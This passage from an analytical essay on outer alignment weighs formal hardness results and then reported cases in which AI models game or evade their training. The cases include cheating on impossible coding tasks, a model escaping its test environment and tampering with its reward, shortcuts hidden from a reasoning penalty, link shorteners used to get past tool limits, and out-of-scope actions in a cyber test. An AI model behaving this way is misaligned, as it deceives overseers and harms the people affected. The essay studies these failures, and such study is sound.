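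The theorem therefore does not support the paper's claim that its results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. People could not supply the bound's 4 billion bits by comparing pairs of answers, but language models learn from far more text than that, and some of it reveals what people want. A proxy can also be safe in this sense without being unhackable, because it may misrank policies that the agent would never choose.

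Marklund and colleagues also show that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent optimises it only weakly. Their limited agent starts from a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies and moves away from it only as far as the gain in proxy reward justifies. A parameter λ sets the weight given to this gain. If two policies have proxy scores of 1 and 0, the agent chooses the first about 52% of the time when λ = 0.1, but more than 99.9% of the time when λ = 10.

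They prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above 0 give an expected true reward higher than V₀. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out to be better than others. The result doesn't give the designer a way to find a suitable λ.

### Agreeing on many objectives

Several people and AI systems can also need a lot of communication to reach a shared understanding of many objectives. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) models this with N agents, M objectives and up to D possible states for each objective. Each objective gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents have different beliefs and private information, and they exchange messages about their estimates of each objective's expected value. They agree when, for every objective, each pair's estimates differ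 by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. In the basic model, the agents cooperate and have unlimited computing power, so communication is the only resource counted.

Under Nayebi's general lower bound, some cases require a number of bits proportional to M · N² · log(1/ε). The proof is in an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025). In its example, each agent has a private random number for each objective, and the objective depends on the sum of these numbers. For any two agents to agree, one must send the other at least log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits, which is about 5.5 bits when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. Each objective uses new numbers, so the total number of bits grows in proportion to M.

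The proof then adds up this number of bits over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of agents. This step is invalid because a single message can help many pairs agree. The agents could pass a running total from one to the next and then pass the final total back. With 100 agents and ε = 0.01, this takes 198 messages of about 19 bits each, or fewer than 4,000 bits, while adding up the pairs gives about 27,000. The number of bits this method uses grows only slightly faster than N, so the example does not establish the factor N².

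The dependence on M is better established, but at 5.5 bits per objective, two agents could agree on a million objectives by exchanging less than a megabyte. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable, but this would follow only if those values were unrelated and astronomically numerous.

A stronger bound also grows with D, the number of possible states, which is about 10³⁰ if a state is described by 100 yes-or-no features. However, this bound covers only agents that first construct a shared set of prior beliefs in a particular way, using messages that change their beliefs only gradually.

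Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is inevitable when the state space is large. One of the supporting results concerns agents that use random samples to compare their beliefs. If their beliefs differ by only ν, they may need about 1/ν samples to detect the difference. But none of the agents in the model maximises a reward, so the result does not show that any of them would exploit a flawed one. Their initial estimates of any objective also differ by at most ν, so when ν is tiny they already agree closely enough. The result does show that random sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters.

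Several of Nayebi's recommendations would still reduce the work required. People could agree on a small set of objectives first, and test AI systems most thoroughly in the situations where failure would be worst. Filtering a system's outputs could reduce the number of states to consider. The agents might also need to agree only on which action is best, not on the exact value of every outcome.

### Checking a finished system

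Checking a finished system cannot always make up for incentives that fail to guarantee good behaviour. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows that no algorithm can determine, for every possible AI program, whether all its outputs are acceptable. This holds even if the designer has a perfect "judge", a program that decides whether any given output is acceptable for a given input.

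This is an application of Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. Suppose a perfect verifier existed. Someone could then write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on the program's own code. The program gives an unacceptable output if the verifier approves it and behaves well if the verifier rejects it, so the verifier is wrong in both cases.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but a designer may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from components that always finish running. An ordinary neural network with a fixed input size is one example, because it performs a fixed number of operations. The designer could in principle run it on every possible input and check each output with the judge, but a network with 100 input bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, far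 too many to check. It takes less computation to use the judge as a shield that replaces any unacceptable output with one known to be safe.

Even a system made of such components may run forever if it calls a language model in a loop. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the system to stop. They point out that this makes the system's alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned or its alignment easy to check.

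The guarantee also requires a limit on the size of the inputs. Without one, a program could take any whole number n, run another program for n steps, and give an unsafe output if and only if the other program has finished by then. The first program always stops, but finding out whether it ever gives an unsafe output means finding out whether the other program ever finishes, which is the undecidable halting problem.

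For systems with a fixed input size, the remaining difficulty is how long they take to check. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that checking whether a powerful system's error rate is below any practical threshold is coNP-complete. Given a logical formula with m variables, the proof builds a policy that is safe on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The policy is therefore safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, which is coNP-complete to check. If the formula is false for any input, the policy's error rate is at least 2^(−m), so the proof applies only to thresholds below 2^(−m).

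This range excludes the practical cases Yao has in mind. Yao gives 10⁻⁹ as an example of a necessary safety standard, which is below 2^(−m) only if m is at most 29. Such a system has at most about 540 million possible inputs, so a computer could check them all. For larger systems, the designer can estimate the error rate by random testing. If 3 million random tests produce no failures, the designer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million, however large m is. Deciding exactly whether the error rate exceeds such a threshold may still be hard, but Yao's proof does not show this.

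Yao emphasises that random testing may not be enough if an attacker or the system itself searches for rare failures. A designer with this concern might require that no input be unsafe, and the hardness proof does apply to that requirement.

Yao also claims that the safe settings of a neural network have measure zero, so a random choice of settings would almost never be safe. Yao argues that some arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe, but also treats the network's safety margin as continuous, which means that a margin above the required minimum stays above it after any sufficiently small change. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, so safe policies were rare but their measure was not zero.

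Elsewhere, Yao states that verification is undecidable. This cannot be true of the systems in the coNP-completeness theorem, because every problem in coNP is decidable.

### Computational, informational and logical limits

These limits have different remedies:

| Kind of limit | Examples | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Forbidding actions at the lowest cost; planning with traps; proving that a network is safe on every input | Enough computing time |
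| Informational | Choosing a discount factor without knowing the transition probabilities; learning which room is safe; Marklund and colleagues' bound; agreeing on many unrelated objectives | More data, knowledge or communication |
| Logical | Making the car visit the petrol station exactly once using an average reward without memory; verifying arbitrary programs | A different kind of reward or a narrower class of systems |

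Computational, informational and logical limits do not generally imply one another. A designer who wants to forbid actions at the lowest cost may know everything about the environment and still face an NP-hard problem. In the two-room example, the calculation is trivial once the robot knows which floor can collapse, but the robot cannot learn that fact by computing. In the earlier two-state example, no Markov reward could make both good policies score higher than both bad ones, and a linear program established this quickly. Even if P equalled NP, the informational and logical limits would remain.

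Checking arbitrary programs is undecidable, so no efficient algorithm can do it, but some narrower classes of systems are easy to check. If a designer has a complete model of an MDP and a table of the agent's actions, a computer can quickly find every state the agent might visit and check whether the agent takes a forbidden action in any of them.

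## What the hardness results mean for outer alignment

Outer alignment requires a training objective under which good behaviour scores highest. The hardness results suggest a pessimistic argument about the chances of finding one:

1. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find rewards that rule out a list of forbidden actions at close to the lowest cost, even with a perfect model of the environment.
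2. Developers of open-ended AI systems have neither a perfect model nor a complete list, so their problem should be at least as hard.
3. They cannot ignore the cost, because nobody wants a system that avoids harm by being useless.
4. They will therefore train systems on rewards that make some unacceptable behaviour pay, and a capable system will find it.

The theorem is correct, and a general problem is at least as hard as any of its special cases. But AI training includes the theorem's problem as a special case only if developers face the same kind of cost. The conclusion also depends on how typical the worst case is, whether training produces systems that maximise their reward, and whether developers get more than one attempt.

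### What the developer pays

Banihashem and colleagues' theorem penalizes new rewards by how far they depart from the old ones. But an AI developer can usually rewrite its reward function freely, and the risk is that the AI becomes less useful.

The theorem's problem becomes easy if the designer only wants to minimise lost usefulness, however much the rewards have to change. The designer can then find the most useful admissible policy by ordinary planning and reward it heavily.

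A pessimist can reply that nobody can do this for a system that writes software or runs experiments, because developers cannot compute the most useful acceptable policy for it and don't set a separate reward for each action in each situation. One grader may score many different tasks, so a correction meant for one task affects others. Shared rewards like this helped make the theorem's problem hard.

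A model can also carry habits from one task to others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that picked up the habit of writing notes to "the reviewer" from tasks that mentioned one, then began doing it on tasks that didn't. The same model exploited a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

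It is therefore plausible that ruling out bad behaviour while keeping a system useful is computationally hard, but the theorem does not show this. A proof would have to measure lost usefulness and use a reward function shared across many situations.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The hardness proof uses an environment with a huge number of copied states. Real training tasks do not look like this, and they may be much easier. But exact solvers have failed on some small incentive problems, and nobody knows how the difficulty of grid worlds compares with that of training a language model.

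A capable agent's search for flaws makes any flaw in a given reward function more dangerous, but it does not make a better reward function harder to compute. Pessimists sometimes argue that designers should expect the worst case because of this search. However, the theorem is about the difficulty of computing a better reward function, and its worst case would arise only if the environment itself were unfavourable.

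Anthropic's account gives some idea of ordinary cases. In April 2026, the company stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. During this time, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its production mix for problems that included exploitable rewards, broken tasks and configuration errors. It allowed them back only after they were fixed.

Most of these flaws sound like mistakes a person could correct once they noticed them. Anthropic was mainly short of people's time. It was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company does not mention any difficulty computing the optimal correction. However, this is evidence only about the flaws it found, and the ones it missed may be harder to fix.

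### Whether training produces a reward maximiser

The theorems assume that the agent adopts a policy with an optimal or nearly optimal score. Training may not produce such an agent, so researchers distinguish outer alignment from inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to reliably pursue whatever objective its designers chose. *Outer Alignment*, by markovial, Pace and Dakara, says that even experienced researchers often cannot tell the two kinds of failure apart. For example, a model that cheats on a coding test may have learned exactly what a flawed grader rewarded, or a broader habit of pleasing graders.

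Training models on tasks with exploitable rewards has produced very different results. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes similar training of two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of exploitable coding tasks. These models learned many ways to cheat but only a slight preference for cheating over honest attempts.

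Anthropic got a much more alarming result with a larger model. It trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 real training tasks that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other computer systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on building biological weapons if this would satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before this training and on several of its public models, and none of them behaved as badly.

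Even this model was not a general reward maximiser. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that the model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and in tests where misbehaviour would not earn a high reward. The paper found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond its current task.

These experiments differ in their models, tasks and amount of training, so they do not show why the results varied so much. They do show that knowing that a reward is exploitable is not enough to predict what a model will learn. Other stages of training matter too. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes many of these properties to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that a model that had learned exploits from flawed rewards could pass them on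 to other models that learned from its outputs.

This weakens the pessimistic argument, because a flawed reward does not always produce a system that exploits it. But it also means that a perfect reward would not guarantee good behaviour. An inexact optimiser does not make the designer's task easier in the formal models either, where a larger ε requires wider margins.

Future models may also focus more on their rewards. OpenAI reports that several frontier models, at intermediate stages of training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward without special prompting. It warns that such reasoning is a poor measure of reward-seeking, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. It is also unclear whether a model that seeks reward does so as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

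### Fixing failures as they appear

The theorems concern a designer who chooses the rewards once, but developers can watch what a model does, correct the reward and train it again. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after identifying it.

Some measurements suggest that this process is working. *Reward Hacking* summarises tests from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, including tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. The table compares how often this model and an earlier one cheated on them.

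| Impossible task | Model | No instruction about cheating | Instructed not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every comparison and responded better to the instruction. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer-use tasks after it was given the instruction. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

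However, repeated correction works only if developers notice each failure and no failure is so harmful that fixing it comes too late. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that exploits sometimes left a model's ordinary performance scores unchanged or improved them, so a developer who watches only those scores could miss the problem.

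Marklund and colleagues object that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. In their energy-grid example, a developer rewards an agent for preventing power cuts and passing safety simulations. Many power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The developer could prohibit both tricks after seeing them, but a catastrophic blackout might already have happened by then.

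Fixing one kind of failure may also leave related ones in place. Anthropic reports substantial progress on its original tests of whether models would blackmail, but its researchers found other worrying behaviour when they wrote new simulations in which failures could cause harm. The researchers were deliberately looking for failures, so this does not show that corrections never generalise.

### What models learn from an incomplete penalty

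A penalty can also make a failure harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too, including what it wrote about those shortcuts.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solutions with features typical of cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

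If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who judged the penalty by the drop in the model's suspicious words would have thought it had succeeded.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the model's reasoning was hidden from the grading process. There, references to cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Google cites this result to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Anthropic also tries to avoid such penalties, but found in spring 2026 that it had accidentally applied them in some runs.

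Like someone who fakes work under a contract, the model could avoid the penalty by changing what the grader saw instead of what the grader was supposed to measure. A larger penalty of the same kind would only have given the model more reason to stay silent.

Other cases involve restrictions with gaps in them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

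- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

The last of these is a simple example of an incomplete rule. The limits on the tool blocked one way of getting a page but not another. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This removed the actions instead of trying to make them unattractive.

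More serious incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The test encourages persistence in getting around obstacles, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

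None of these cases tests the complexity theorems, because nobody started with a complete list of forbidden actions and searched for the smallest rewards that would rule them out. The Google run went wrong because the penalty was applied to the wrong thing, and the others show what a model may do when its instructions and restrictions leave something out. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the cybersecurity incidents but does not think they were the only cause.

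### How human contracts manage with gaps

Human employers also leave much out of their incentives. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything, writing more terms takes time, and courts cannot always check whether someone has met the terms.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a human worker with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way and the reward doesn't mention it, the robot will knock it over. A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because the worker understands that law and social norms add implied terms to the contract. The paper proposes building AI systems that can fill gaps in a similar way, by working out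 what the surrounding community would expect.

Human contracts work without listing every prohibited act, which is a good reason to doubt that safe AI behaviour requires a complete list. The usual reply is that these contracts work because people can enforce the implied terms. A worker who breaks a vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. An AI system has no wages or career to lose, and developers can penalise only the violations they discover, although human contracts also fail when workers can hide what they do.

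Language models are trained on a lot of text about what people expect of one another, so they may already have learned most of the implied terms. Getting them to act on this knowledge is harder. For example, Anthropic's model trained on 80 exploitable tasks presumably retained the knowledge that cyberattacks are wrong, but did not always act on it.

An agent also has to recognise which situation it is in. In some of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggests that when the models saw evidence of this, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The company now asks evaluators to state in every prompt what is in and out of scope, and to write limits as instructions,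 such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. These changes make the contract more complete but still leave much of it to the model's judgement.

### Relying on more than reward

Developers can explain principles to a model instead of only rewarding and penalising its actions. An explanation may cover cases that no list of actions includes. For example, a model that understands why it should not break into a server also has a reason to leave other people's accounts alone. Anthropic cites the report *Teaching Claude why* among its evidence of progress on the blackmail tests. Anthropic has also found that training tasks designed to teach aligned behaviour can substantially reduce cheating.

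Developers still have to train the model to follow the principles, and they may do this by scoring its behaviour against them, which produces another imperfect reward. Marklund and colleagues count a written constitution among the possible sources of a proxy reward, so they would apply their information bound to it too. But that bound is weakest where one outcome reveals a lot about others, which is where explanations should help most. A more practical concern is that a model may follow its principles mainly when it thinks someone is testing it. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more about their situation as reinforcement learning progressed, and notes that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

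Another approach is human oversight, which can stop a harmful action even if the reward makes it attractive. Anthropic now uses an automated classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect and alerts a person. Oversight can also supply information that the designer lacked at the start. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning people's preferences while it works. People would then need to judge only the situations that arise, although they might not understand a new one well enough to judge it in time.

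Models do too much for people to supervise them closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of model activity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years. The search found four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. But one of the four had happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it.

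If training penalises whatever a monitor detects, the model may learn to avoid detection, as the Google run suggests. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to prevent this. Human judgement can also fail, as it did when the reviewers dismissed correct warnings.

Limiting a model's capability offers protection even when developers have not found every flaw. They can stop training early or penalise the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In Marklund and colleagues' model of a limited agent, this amounts to multiplying each policy's starting probability by e^(λr), where r is the policy's proxy reward and λ is the weight on that reward, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model initially cheats 1% of the time and cheating earns 1 more unit of proxy reward than honest work. The cheating rate rises to about 2.7% with λ = 1, but to about 60% with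 λ = 5.

The same limit makes penalties less effective. If cheating earns 1 less than honest work, training with λ = 1 reduces the rate of cheating only from 1% to about 0.4%. The more a developer trusts the reward, the higher they would therefore want λ to be.

Limiting capability also limits what AI can do for people. Marklund and colleagues point out that very capable AI is promising largely because it could do things people do not know how to do, such as cure a disease without being told the method. Training a model to imitate human actions avoids rewarding dangerous ways of reaching an outcome, but it gives up much of this benefit. The loss may be acceptable for routine tasks, but the pressure to relax the limits is greatest for tasks where people cannot easily judge the results.
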